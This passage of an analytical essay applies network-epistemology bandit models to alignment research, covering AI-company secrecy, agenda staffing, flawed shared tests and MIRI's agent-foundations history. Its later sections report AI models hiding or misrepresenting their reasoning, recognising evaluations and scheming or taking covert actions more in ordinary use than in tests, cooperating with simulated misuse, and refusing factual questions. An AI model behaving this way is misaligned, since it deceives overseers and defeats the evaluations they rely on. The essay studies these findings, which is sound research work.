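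Choosing respondents would be difficult. The *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025) already includes questions from the LessWrong team, so adding a few more would take little work, but it reaches only people who use the site and would exaggerate the site's importance. Researchers could instead sample conference authors, company safety teams, fellowship alumni and forum writers, and report each group's results separately. Employees of AI companies might be unable to say which unpublished results had influenced them.

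Online records could supplement the answers. *AI discourse analyzed* maps discussion of AI by starting with about 50 Twitter accounts and tracing whom they follow, but following an account doesn't show that someone reads it. The forums' operators could measure reading more directly by counting how many active researchers open each post while logged in, and publishing only the totals.

None of this would show by itself that reading a result caused anyone to change direction. To test that, surveyors could ask researchers about their plans, send a random half of the researchers summaries of results they had not seen, and ask everyone about their plans again six months later. If discouraging summaries led many people to drop an approach, and most of the field normally saw such results within weeks, alignment research would have the two features that make Zollman's communities prone to premature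 consensus. If people hardly changed their plans, hiding results from them would achieve little.

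## What does secrecy at AI companies do to the network?

Company secrecy makes many of the links in the network one-way. Employees of AI companies can read the forums and the public papers, but outsiders can't read what the companies keep private. Most of the models so far assume that linked researchers see each other's results.

Suppose a field has 100 researchers, 20 at each of three companies and 40 elsewhere. Company researchers share all their results with colleagues at the same company and none with anyone else, while the other 40 publish everything. Each company researcher then sees the results of 59 others, and each outsider sees those of 39. This leaves 5,100 of the 9,900 possible one-way links, a density of 0.52.

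Zollman's argument for fewer links doesn't obviously favour this arrangement. Among his six-person networks of equal density, those in which people's contacts were also linked to each other did worse, and here everyone in a company is linked to everyone else in it. Results that mislead by chance reach only 20 people if they come from inside a company, but they still reach all 100 if they come from the outsiders.

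### What the companies keep back

Google DeepMind's rules are the best documented. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI (Nolan, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, 2026). The newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists (The Next Web, *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research.

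Outsiders know less about how OpenAI and Anthropic decide what to publish. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out how the company built and trained the model, citing competition and safety. Anthropic said the same year that it generally doesn't publish work that would make AI more capable, though it publishes a lot of safety research.

Both companies also have models that outsiders can't use. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who describe unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies permanently.

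Employees who talk to outsiders take a risk. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, the Wall Street Journal reported (cited in Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). DeepMind staff have petitioned against a contract term that forbids them to criticise the company, even after they leave. Google says it doesn't plan to enforce the term against former employees and has begun removing it from new contracts but not from old ones (The A.V. Club, *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*).

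### A model of one-way evidence

Wu (2022), in *Epistemic advantage on the margin*, simulates what happens when a dominant social group ignores what a marginalised group has learned. Both groups work on the bandit problem. Members of the marginalised group learn from everyone's results, while members of the dominant group learn only from their own group's. The model works the same way if the marginalised group refuses to share its results, so a secretive company is in the position of the marginalised group.

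The ignored group found the truth more often and faster than the group that ignored it, and generally more often than a community in which everyone shared everything.

For example, suppose a company researcher and an outsider both start with a credence of 0.66 in the better approach, like Dora in Zollman's medical example, and both get bad results from their first tests. If they share results, both abandon the approach for good. If the company keeps its result secret, only the insider sees both results and gives up, while the outsider tests again. One time in three, the outsider never gives up, and the insider eventually returns to the approach after seeing her results.

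Suppose the outsider's first two tests go badly and the insider's first two go well. If they had shared their results, these would have cancelled out and left both at 0.66. With secrecy, the outsider stops testing and never hears that the approach worked for someone else. In Wu's simulations, this split can last forever, with the secretive group right and the others wrong. The opposite split can't last, because the secretive group keeps seeing the others' successes.

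Seeing more results explains only part of the secretive group's advantage. When Wu reduced its members' links until they had no more sources than anyone else, they still found the truth more often than the other group, though generally more slowly. A company whose staff read only some of the public work could still benefit from secrecy.

In another variation, members of the dominant group discount the other group's results but don't ignore them. The lasting split disappears, because even discounted evidence eventually persuades the dominant group. Outsiders who read a company's safety claims but can't check them may be in a similar position. In this model, they are better off with evidence they only partly trust than with none.

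### Whether someone has to know or everyone does

In a later chapter of her dissertation, *Those Who Know Better*, Wu (2023) applies the idea directly to industrial science. She uses the version of the bandit model with running tallies and a difficult problem, in which the two options succeed 50% and 49% of the time. Twelve researchers form two groups of six, and each makes one try per round. The first two columns of figures below are her results. The other two are calculated from them, assuming that groups that share nothing succeed or fail independently.

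| Who withholds results | First group is right | Second group is right | At least one is right | Both are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 58% | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| The first group | 63% | 56% | 63% | 56% |
| Both groups | 56% | 56% | 81% | 31% |

Wu concludes that each group has a reason to withhold its results. A group that withholds while the other shares raises its own chance of being right from 58% to 63%. If the other group withholds, sharing or withholding makes no difference to that chance. Wu calls this a weak form of the prisoner's dilemma and suggests that the results may support policies requiring industry to share.

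In the last row, where neither group shares, each does slightly worse than it would in an open community, but there is an 81% chance that at least one of them ends up with the better option. This is the best argument that secrecy unintentionally helps alignment research. If three companies can't see one another's discouraging results, they are less likely to abandon the same agenda at the same time.

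But the groups in that row disagree half the time, and they can't find out which of them is right unless they eventually compare evidence. The experiments in which people worked apart and then together included this step, but a company that never publishes its results leaves it out.

If one company finds a better way to align its models and keeps it secret, its own models may be safer while its competitors' are not. An 81% chance that someone has the right method is therefore not very reassuring if every company that builds a dangerous system needs it.

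The figures depend on the sizes of the groups. When the secretive group makes up two thirds of the community, it is right 67% of the time and the rest 55%. Secrecy does less well in landscape models. Wu simulated 100 people on NK landscapes, and the secretive group beat a fully open community in only a little over half of the settings. It tended to lose when it was small, because too few people searched around a promising approach before switching to copy something the others had published. The sharing group nearly always did worse than it would have in an open community.

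### Which results stay hidden

Wu's secretive group withholds everything. Real companies publish some results and hold back others, so outsiders see a biased sample.

Suppose a method for finding hidden goals in AI models works in four tests out of ten, and a company publishes every success but only a third of the failures. Readers see four successes and two failures and conclude that the method works 67% of the time instead of 40%. In the bandit model, excessive optimism like this eventually corrects itself but excessive pessimism may not, so hiding successes is more dangerous than hiding failures.

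Companies have reasons to hide both successes and failures. The restrictions at DeepMind reportedly made it harder to publish commercially valuable techniques and work that might expose weaknesses in its products. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that, according to researchers, the company held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. A paper that exposes a flaw in a product is also evidence that the method used to find it works, so outsiders may underestimate the method if the company withholds the paper.

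A fixed delay does much less damage than selective publication. If every result came out six months late, readers would still get an unbiased sample, and bad news would spread in stages, much as Zollman recommends. But DeepMind's reported embargo covers only the papers the company chooses.

Companies also repeat failures that others hide, though this isn't always a waste. Suppose an approach that works fails on a team's first attempt 30% of the time. If one company tries it and the others give up when they hear it failed, the field loses the approach 30% of the time. If three companies each try it without hearing from the others, the chance that all three fail is 0.3³, or about 3%. But if the approach doesn't work, two of the three spend months learning what the first could have told them.

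MIRI's experience shows how secrecy hurts outsiders. In 2018 the institute announced that it would keep most of its new research private by default, partly because it worried that the results could speed up the development of dangerous AI. Two years later it reported that this research had largely failed. Other researchers learned that MIRI had lost hope in the work, but most couldn't examine the results to judge whether it had given up too early. They had a respected group's opinion but little of the evidence behind it, which is how an information cascade starts.

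Unreleased models create a further problem that isn't in Wu's simulations. Both of her groups can test the same options, but outside alignment researchers can't run experiments on the models that matter most. Mills's sources say that the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written misleading accounts of it. If an outside team is developing a way to catch bad behaviour by reading a model's written reasoning, its method may work well on every public model while insiders already have reason to doubt it. The team can read about this in the press, but it can't see the data or test a modified method on the internal models.

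Secrecy may also harm the companies. In Wu's model, the secretive group gains because the other group keeps exploring and sharing what it finds. If researchers can learn little about the stronger internal models from experiments on weaker public ones, outside work is less useful to insiders. Each company then becomes more like an isolated group, and isolated groups did slightly worse than an open community.

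### Links that secrecy doesn't cut

The companies are less isolated from one another than their publication rules suggest, because people change jobs. Nolan reports an analysis by Zeki Data, a company that tracks technical staff, of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind over twelve months. Of these, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. The figures cover all kinds of AI research, so alignment researchers may move more or less often.

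Someone who moves to another company may not be free to reveal her old employer's results, but she will remember which approaches disappointed her. She may steer her new colleagues away from them without explaining why. This prevents some wasted work, but it also makes the companies' decisions less independent. In the example above, suppose half of the 30% failure rate comes from a mistaken assumption that all three teams share because their members trained or worked together. The chance that all three fail then rises from about 3% to about 15%.

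Researchers also share opinions more freely than evidence. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes company researchers who often post on X, criticise rival companies and sign joint letters. After one Anthropic researcher resigned and publicly attacked the company's safety practices, several colleagues who still worked there endorsed his concerns. These exchanges can warn the public about a danger. But if researchers can share their opinions but not their findings with people at other companies, this communication makes deference and cascades more likely.

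Companies do sometimes share findings on purpose. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models often refused to answer factual questions when they were unsure, and Anthropic found that some of OpenAI's models cooperated too readily with simulated misuse. Because each company had developed its tests separately, the exchange could reveal problems that a company's own tests had missed, though it didn't cover unreleased models.

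Cooperation has since grown. In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). The three companies plan to launch a joint body for safety standards by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Common standards don't require anyone to share results, and they could lead every company to rely on the same tests.

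If the companies did share results with each other, it would matter whether they also published them. Wu briefly tested a community with one open group and two secretive ones. The secretive groups did even better when they shared with each other but still withheld from the open group. In her model, this sharing doesn't help the open group, which sees only its own results either way. It also gives the two secretive groups a single pool of evidence, so they are more likely to give up the same approach together.

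## Is alignment hard in the way that makes sparse communication useful?

In the bandit model, fewer links help when the rival options look nearly alike, each round brings little evidence, and few people gather it. Secrecy, or any other gap in communication, can protect alignment research from premature consensus only if the research is hard in this way. Rosenstock and colleagues found that the network tended to matter most in settings where communities took longest to settle. They also acknowledge that nobody has a good sense of which real communities the model describes. Whether alignment research meets the model's conditions varies a great deal from one agenda to another.

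### How many people test each approach

In 2025 about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety at nearly 70 organisations, an average of about nine each. Any total depends on which work is counted. The forum post *PSA* (2026) argues that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, and names only a handful of groups that do. A commenter who also counted research on today's models estimated that a few hundred people do direct alignment work.

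Even a few hundred sounds like enough. In Rosenstock and colleagues' simulations, a complete network of 100 researchers failed in fewer than 1% of runs on a difficult problem. But those 100 were all choosing between the same two options, while alignment researchers divide themselves among dozens of agendas. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates how many full-time staff each one has:

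| Agenda | What it involves | Estimated staff |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | Adjusting a model's behaviour through further training | More than 500 |
| Safeguards | Filters and monitors around a model in use | More than 100 |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | Reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble | 10–100 |
| Control | Getting useful work safely out of a model that may be hostile | 5–50 |
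| Weak-to-strong generalisation | Using weaker models to supervise stronger ones | 2–20 |
| Natural abstractions | A theory of how minds and AI systems form concepts | 1–10 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | A mathematical theory of intelligent agents | 3 |

These are rough guesses. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information.

The number of independent groups matters more than the number of people. For M people with independent starting opinions, the limit on how often a complete network fails averages 1/(M − 1), or 0.2% for 500 people. But if those 500 work in five teams, and each team's leader decides what the team works on, M is five and the limit is 25%, the same as for five researchers who each decide for themselves. A large team may also produce only one set of results at a time, so adding staff doesn't necessarily add evidence.

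### How much each round reveals

Nobody knows how close the rival agendas are in quality, but researchers can respond only to the differences they see in their results. Experiments on current models can show small differences quickly because a team can run the same test thousands of times. Conceptual work seldom gives a decisive result. Someone may spend a year trying to define what it would mean for an AI system to accept correction and end up with a partial answer that colleagues interpret in different ways.

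Two invented cases show how much this matters. In the first, five groups test a new monitor that catches sabotage in 55% of test cases, against 50% for the old monitor. In the second, three groups try a new conceptual approach. Each attempt takes a year, and 55% of attempts end in recognisable progress, against 50% for the established approach. The formula for misleading batches, Φ(−2e√n), gives these chances that the new option looks worse than it is by enough to mislead people:

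| Invented case | Tries per group in each round | One group's results mislead | All groups' pooled results mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| New monitor | 1,000 | 0.08% | Less than one in a billion |
| New monitor, with expensive tests | 100 | 16% | 1.3% |
| New conceptual approach | 1 | 46% | 43% |
| The same, if 70% of attempts make progress | 1 | 34% | 24% |

The formula is only approximate for so few tries, but the exact chances in the last two rows are at most about four percentage points lower.

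Sharing results almost eliminates the problem for the monitor but hardly helps with the conceptual approach. With the conceptual approach, the three groups would need about 540 attempts, taking 180 years, to bring the chance of a misleading batch down to 1%. Even if 70% of attempts made progress, they would need about 11 years.

Isolation could also help in the conceptual case. Suppose all three groups start with a credence of 0.6 in the new approach and believe its success rate is either 55% or 45%. If they share every outcome, all three eventually give it up about half the time. If each sees only its own outcomes, each gives it up about 55% of the time, but all three do so only about 16% of the time.

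However, an attempt at conceptual work can reveal more than a coin toss does. A failed proof may show exactly which assumption caused the failure, and a single counterexample can settle a question that no number of ambiguous attempts would. The *Shallow Review* lists several theoretical critiques of this kind, including *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*, about the Alignment Research Center, which develops mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave. A group that never showed its work to outsiders would lose this criticism. So the calculation supports shielding groups from one another's discouraging but inconclusive results, but not from objections.

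### What one agenda reveals about another

In the bandit model, lock-in is permanent only if work on one option reveals nothing about the other. Much of alignment research doesn't fit this assumption, because the same result often bears on several agendas. The *Shallow Review* lists one paper, on using debate between AI systems in a safety argument, under three headings. It lists *Subliminal Learning*, on how models pass on traits through seemingly unrelated data, under both emergent misalignment and the study of odd model behaviour.

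Even a small overlap would prevent permanent lock-in. Suppose everyone has abandoned the new monitor, but ten tests of the old one reveal as much about the new one as a single direct test would. Five groups running 1,000 tests each would then produce the equivalent of 500 direct tests every round. The combined result would be misleading only about 1% of the time, so the groups would soon have reason to reconsider the new monitor.

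Experiments and theory probably overlap much less. Training a model to give honest answers reveals little about whether a mathematical proposal for making an AI system accept shutdown contains an error. Theoretical agendas also differ in their basic concepts, so progress on one may not help anyone judge another. Theoretical agendas are closer to the bandit model's separate options than experimental agendas are.

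### Success that nobody can observe yet

The dispute in the comments on *PSA* is largely about whether experiments on today's models provide any evidence about superintelligence. The commenter who counted a few hundred researchers expects many of today's techniques and lessons to remain important as AI becomes more powerful. These include ways to supervise work that people can't easily check and a better understanding of how models generalise from their training. Another commenter set out the opposing view, without fully endorsing it, that today's easiest methods may work only because the models are weak, so researchers who aim to align current models will tend to choose methods that later fail.

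If the first view is right, experimental alignment research is fairly easy by the standards of the bandit model, and sparse communication would mostly slow it down. If the second is right, a thousand successful tests on current models might contain no information about the question that matters most.

That second situation is worse than a difficult bandit problem. If nobody can run an informative experiment, limiting communication between researchers can preserve their disagreement but can't resolve it. Deference to central figures then becomes a bigger worry than the spread of unlucky results.

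Between these extremes, tests might become more informative as models improve. It would then be valuable to keep working on an agenda until people can test it properly, even if today's results look poor. The *PSA* commenter sees a similar case for methods designed to work at any level of capability, because there is a real chance incremental methods will break down when AI starts to improve very quickly.

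### When everyone uses the same flawed test

So far the errors have been random, so more data would eventually correct them. A flawed test produces systematic errors, which point the same way every time. If the test shifts the measured success rate by b, the chance of being misled becomes Φ(−2(e + b)√n). Suppose the test that everyone uses understates the new monitor's success rate by eight percentage points, so a monitor that really catches 55% of sabotage appears to catch 47%:

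| Test | 100 tries | 1,000 tries | 5,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 16% | 0.08% | Less than one in a billion |
| Understates the rate by eight points | 73% | 97% | More than 99.99% |

With the flawed test, more data makes the wrong answer more certain, and cutting links between groups barely helps. A group that sees only its own 1,000 tries has a 3% chance of reaching the right answer by luck, and if it does, it will probably abandon that answer after its next batch.

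If the test instead overstated how well the new option works, the excessive optimism would be just as persistent, because repeating the test couldn't correct it.

Alignment tests may have such a flaw, because models can often tell when they are being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence from several companies. Anthropic looked inside a model and found signs that it recognised a test in about 26% of the problems in a well-known set of programming tasks, and in 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding. The same signs appeared in under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share.

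Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change how a model behaves in it. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found stronger evidence that it can. A model took more covert actions when they suppressed its reasoning about whether it was in a test, and fewer when they introduced such reasoning. Some of the good behaviour in their tests therefore depended on the model recognising that it was being tested.

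Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as the rate of a behaviour in test-like settings minus its rate in ordinary use. In their hypothetical example, a model schemes in 5% of tests and the differential is −20 percentage points, so it schemes in 25% of ordinary use. A company with a limit of 10% would approve the model based on the tests.

They also prove that an overall score can't reveal the differential. Suppose one model always behaves well in test-like settings and never does in ordinary ones, while another behaves well half the time in both. Both models would average 50% on a benchmark that draws equally from the two settings, however many times it is run. To tell the models apart, evaluators have to compare behavior between the settings. That comparison may be impossible for the most serious risks. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that many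 of these risks arise only in high-stakes tasks for which companies probably don't yet use AI, so a model could reasonably suspect a test from the task alone.

Behaviour in tests also cannot show why a model acts differently when it notices that it is being tested. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a model that has overfitted to the quirks of tests from one that adapts its behaviour to pursue different aims in different settings. The two look the same during testing, although the second is much more dangerous.

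Research on emergent misalignment illustrates a more ordinary kind of systematic error. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as risky financial advice, starts to behave badly in general. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on bad advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. About 40 examples of good advice seemed to cure the model, and it then resisted the second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the model became misaligned again.

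Repeating the original experiment would have produced the same falsely reassuring result each time, because the difference in length was built into the training data. Rao and colleagues studied only one base model, so their result may not hold for others. They measured misalignment with eight questions and a scoring rule from earlier studies, and had another AI model score the answers. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) also uses an AI judge, with the same instructions in several experiments. If a judge systematically misreads some kinds of answer, every result that depends on it will share that error.

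Using different tests is better protection than having fewer links between groups. Suppose any test has a one-in-four chance of a serious flaw. If three groups share a test, there is a 25% chance that it misleads all of them. If each group develops its own test independently, the chance that all three are flawed is 1/64, or about 1.6%. In most other cases where a test is flawed, the groups will get conflicting results and can look for the reason, but they will notice the conflict only if they communicate their results to each other.

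Some researchers are already looking for these flaws. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides a tool for measuring how easily models recognise particular benchmarks as tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on one advanced model's alignment because the model too often mentioned being tested. The simulated researchers lack this safeguard against doubtful data, since they update on every result as if the test were sound.

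### The cost of slow agreement

Sparsely connected communities need more time, and alignment researchers may not have it. In 2025, the *Shallow Review* collected the dates AI company leaders had given for fully automating AI research, which ranged from mid-2027 to 2035. Some in the field now think superintelligence is about as likely as not to arrive within two or three years.

Suppose a densely connected field has a 90% chance of settling on the better approach, and a sparser one has a 95% chance but takes longer. Suppose also that the field must settle before some unknown deadline, which has an even chance of arriving in any 30-month period that it hasn't already arrived before. An extra delay of d months then multiplies the chance of being in time by 2^(−d/30). The sparser field does better only if

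$$0.95 \times 2^{-d/30} > 0.90$$

which means a delay of less than about ten weeks. If the even-chance period were 15 years instead, the field could afford about 14 months. In Zollman's simulations, the sparsest networks often took several times as long as the complete one, so a delay of ten weeks would be hard to achieve if the dense field itself needed a year or more.

This calculation assumes a field has to agree before anyone can use the right answer. But a company can combine several methods, and a group that has found a good one can offer it to developers while other researchers still disagree. Slow agreement does less harm in these cases. It does the most harm when a single decision depends on the answer, as when a developer has to decide whether a method is reliable enough to justify releasing a much more capable model.

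A short deadline also makes a wrong consensus more harmful, because the field has less time to discover its mistake and rebuild an abandoned agenda. This is a good reason to keep some people working on unpopular approaches, but a weaker reason to withhold results from them, since they would lose time repeating other people's failures.

### Which agendas meet the conditions

The largest alignment agendas don't meet the conditions that make sparse communication useful. Iterative alignment and safeguards have many researchers, who can run large numbers of tests on current models and learn from related work. The main danger is that the tests measure the wrong thing, and this remains a danger however the researchers communicate. AI systems that run experiments will give these agendas more data but won't make a flawed test more accurate.

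The very smallest agendas fail for a different reason, which is that they have hardly any communication links to cut. The *Shallow Review* names only one researcher for the brain-like AI agenda, which aims to understand human social instincts and build something similar into AI. Whether such an agenda continues depends mostly on one person's judgment and funding.

The conditions plausibly hold in between, where several independent groups pursue the same conceptual question, attempts take months or years, and failures are hard to interpret. Good candidates are work on corrigibility, which aims to make AI systems accept correction, and work on natural abstractions. Some experimental agendas could also qualify if each experiment is expensive and the effect is small. The *Shallow Review* gives staff estimates for eight theoretical agendas. These total between 14 and 73 people, probably with some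 counted more than once. Zollman's argument may therefore apply to a few dozen researchers, in a field where more than 500 people work on iterative alignment alone.

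## Did early alignment research settle too soon on agent foundations?

Agent foundations made up most of technical alignment research in 2014, but it is now one of the field's small theoretical agendas. If the field has ever reached a consensus too soon, this is the most likely case.

For the bandit model to explain what happened, four things would have to be true:

1. Researchers knew of another approach.
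2. They gave it up, or never took it up, because of weak or misleading evidence.
3. They did so together because the same evidence had reached all of them.
4. Hardly anyone tested it for a long time afterwards.

### What MIRI proposed

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) set out the agenda that MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, was following. Soares and Fallenstein explain its purpose with an analogy to chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because chess moves, unlike steps in a calculation, don't follow necessarily from what came before. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could play perfectly in principle, by searching the tree of all possible continuations. No computer can search the whole tree, but without that idealised description it would be hard to say why any practical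 shortcut should work. Soares and Fallenstein wanted the same kind of description for intelligent agents in general.

One of their problems is logical uncertainty. Someone who hasn't calculated the trillionth digit of pi might reasonably give each possible digit a probability of 10%. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this, because the digit follows from the definition of pi and so should be certain. Real reasoners have limited time to work out consequences, so a theory of good reasoning has to cover such cases.

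The shutdown problem is another example. An agent that scores 10 points for finishing a task and nothing if someone presses its off button has a reason to stop people from reaching the button. If its designers award 12 points for being shut down, it has a reason to press the button itself. If they award exactly 10, it has no reason to do either, but it also has no reason to repair a broken button. Soares and Fallenstein call one technique of this kind a partial solution.

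Soares and Fallenstein chose problems that people could make progress on immediately, that few others were studying, that mattered for alignment in particular, and that would be unsafe to leave to an AI. MIRI (2015) added that it looked for problems that would remain unsolved even if the task were much easier, for instance with vast computing power and very simple goals. Soares and Fallenstein made no assumption about when advanced AI would arrive. They accepted that the work might prove irrelevant, but thought it riskier to make no preparations.

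### The field around it

Hardly anyone else was doing technical work when the agenda appeared. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimates what organisations spent on reducing the risk from superintelligent machines:

| Year | Total spending | Who did the technical work |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | MIRI, with a little at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute |
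| 2015 | $3.3 million | MIRI and the first few industry researchers |
| 2016 | $6.6 million | MIRI (seven research fellows), Google DeepMind (three or four researchers), a few people at OpenAI and Google Brain, and many small academic projects |

These figures leave out computer scientists who worked on related topics, such as proving software correct, but didn't think of their work as AI safety.

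Much of the academic work came from a $10 million programme that Elon Musk funded at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. According to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*, the institute asked for proposals in the first half of 2015 and planned to award about $6 million in the first round. More than 50 organisations had AI safety programmes by 2016.

In June 2016, researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Olah (2016) introduced the paper in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, calling most earlier discussion hypothetical and speculative and arguing for grounding it in real machine learning. *Concrete Problems* covers side effects, systems that exploit flaws in their reward, supervision of work that people can't check often enough, safe exploration, and situations unlike those in training. It suggests both theoretical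 work and experiments, such as building toy environments full of traps to see whether an agent can learn to avoid them.

Paul Christiano, one of its co-authors, was also developing his own programme, in which AI systems would learn to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. In 2017 he and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots by having people choose the better of two video clips. AI companies later used the same basic method to train chatbots.

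MIRI was changing too, and in *New paper* (2016) it announced a second agenda, on machine learning, which would take about half of its researchers' time. The new agenda was meant to help if advanced AI came fairly soon and grew out of existing methods. MIRI said that agent foundations started with the least understood long-term problems and *Concrete Problems* with those most relevant to current systems. It also listed a good deal of overlap between the two agendas.

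### The funder's review

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, conducted the fullest outside assessment of agent foundations when it considered funding MIRI in 2016. Four technical advisers and eight academics reviewed recent results that MIRI considered among its best. Most found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The funder judged the output roughly equal to what a bright graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisers generally doubted that solving the agenda's problems was crucial to reducing the risk from advanced AI, and they strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

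Open Philanthropy gave a grant of $500,000 after deciding against one of $1.5 million a year for two years. It made the grant partly to increase the diversity of approaches in the field.

The four advisers (Christiano, Olah, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt) had all co-written *Concrete Problems*, so the main judges of agent foundations had helped write the rival agenda. This doesn't make them wrong, and most of the academics were unimpressed too. Christiano, who had thought about these questions the longest, tended to be the most favourable of the four. But the advisers' opinions were less independent than those of four unconnected people would have been.

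MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed without far more discussion than they had time for, whether or not the research was going well. If that is right, an unimpressed reviewer is only weak evidence that the research is poor. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a reviewer is unimpressed 95% of the time when the research is poor and 80% of the time when it is good. An unimpressed reviewer then multiplies the odds that the research is good by 0.84 (0.80/0.95) and an impressed one by 4 (0.20/0.05), so it would take about eight unimpressed reviewers to offset one impressed one.

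Something like this happened the following year, when a leading machine learning researcher gave a very positive review of logical induction, MIRI's new result on logical uncertainty. Open Philanthropy then awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of its budget. It remained sceptical of the research overall, and the grant was also larger because Open Philanthropy now funded more groups and worried less about appearing to endorse this one. It said it had not previously found anyone so well qualified who was so excited about the research. An enthusiastic review is weaker evidence if the funder asked many people before finding one, so this review was probably weaker evidence than the factor of four suggests.

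### Checking the four requirements

Researchers knew of alternatives in 2014. Soares and Fallenstein discuss machines that learn human values from examples, and they call methods for inferring someone's goals from their behaviour a good start. A commenter on the forum post *MIRI's technical research agenda* doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before advanced AI existed, and said that even a primitive prototype was immensely valuable for thinking about safety. So the idea of working with real systems was available, although the systems of the time could do very little.

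The history doesn't meet the second requirement. Researchers don't seem to have turned away from machine learning because of unlucky tests like those in Zollman's medical example. MIRI preferred theory because of arguments, which may have been wrong, about which problems were neglected and which mistakes would be hardest to correct later.

Communication is also unlikely to have caused any premature consensus. MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute did nearly all the work in 2014, and cutting the one link between them would not have created a third group with different ideas. In the bandit model, a community with only two or three independent decision-makers often fails to find the better option, however its members communicate.

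Finally, the lack of tests didn't last. *Concrete Problems* appeared about a year and a half after MIRI's agenda, and experiments followed quickly. In the usual account of peptic ulcers, by comparison, researchers neglected bacteria for about three decades.

A simpler explanation is that the field was tiny and its founders decided what it worked on. MIRI's agenda dominated because MIRI employed most of the people. When other organisations began hiring, their researchers brought their own interests, and agent foundations lost its dominance without anyone having to refute it. In early 2017 AI Impacts still considered MIRI's agenda the largest coherent research project in the field, and recommended supporting researchers who would take *Concrete Problems* and other agendas forward. AI Impacts wanted more diversity, but its recommendation also shows that rival agendas already existed and that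 people outside MIRI didn't regard the question as settled.

Agent foundations may also have been a reasonable bet at the time. Open Philanthropy's advisers had general doubts about its relevance, but they thought it would help least if transformative AI came soon and through deep learning. Someone who gave that scenario a 20% chance in 2014 would have seen an 80% chance of avoiding the agenda's worst case. Large language models have since made the scenario look much more likely, but nobody could experiment on them in 2014. The bet is easier to defend as one institute's choice than as the only technical project of nearly the whole field. Even a 20% chance would have justified assigning a few people to work on learning systems from the start.

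### Did the field give up agent foundations too soon?

MIRI's leaders think the rest of the field has instead settled too soon on methods that are easy to test on existing models. They see most alignment research as avoiding the central difficulties. This version meets more of the requirements for premature consensus, because agent foundations was a known approach, the evidence against it was weak, and both the funder's assessment and MIRI's later statements were public.

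The most widely read of those statements, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), is easy to misunderstand. It announced the failure of the institute's main private project, not of agent foundations. Researchers on that project, which began in 2017, looked for a way other than today's kind of machine learning to build AI that people could align. Nate Soares, then the executive director, couldn't say whether it had failed because of MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the problem or a flaw in the underlying theory. MIRI stopped partly because progress was too slow for the time Soares thought was left.

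Agent foundations research continued alongside it. MIRI singled out two pieces of public work from that year. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames were a new way to describe the boundary between an agent and its surroundings. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism was a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses being considered. Some readers still took the announcement to mean that MIRI was abandoning agent foundations, and a MIRI employee corrected them in a forum discussion. A researcher who had read only the headline could have wrongly concluded that agent foundations had failed.

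MIRI next moved away from technical research in general, rather than adopting a rival agenda. In early 2024 it said its priorities were now policy and public communication, aimed at an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. It planned to continue some research but no longer expected the field to solve alignment in time.

Agent foundations still had people to test it. The few dozen people working on theoretical agendas in 2025 probably outnumber the seven research fellows MIRI had in 2016, although the two counts don't cover quite the same work. Theory has become a small part of a much larger field, but work on it continues, including on Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda.

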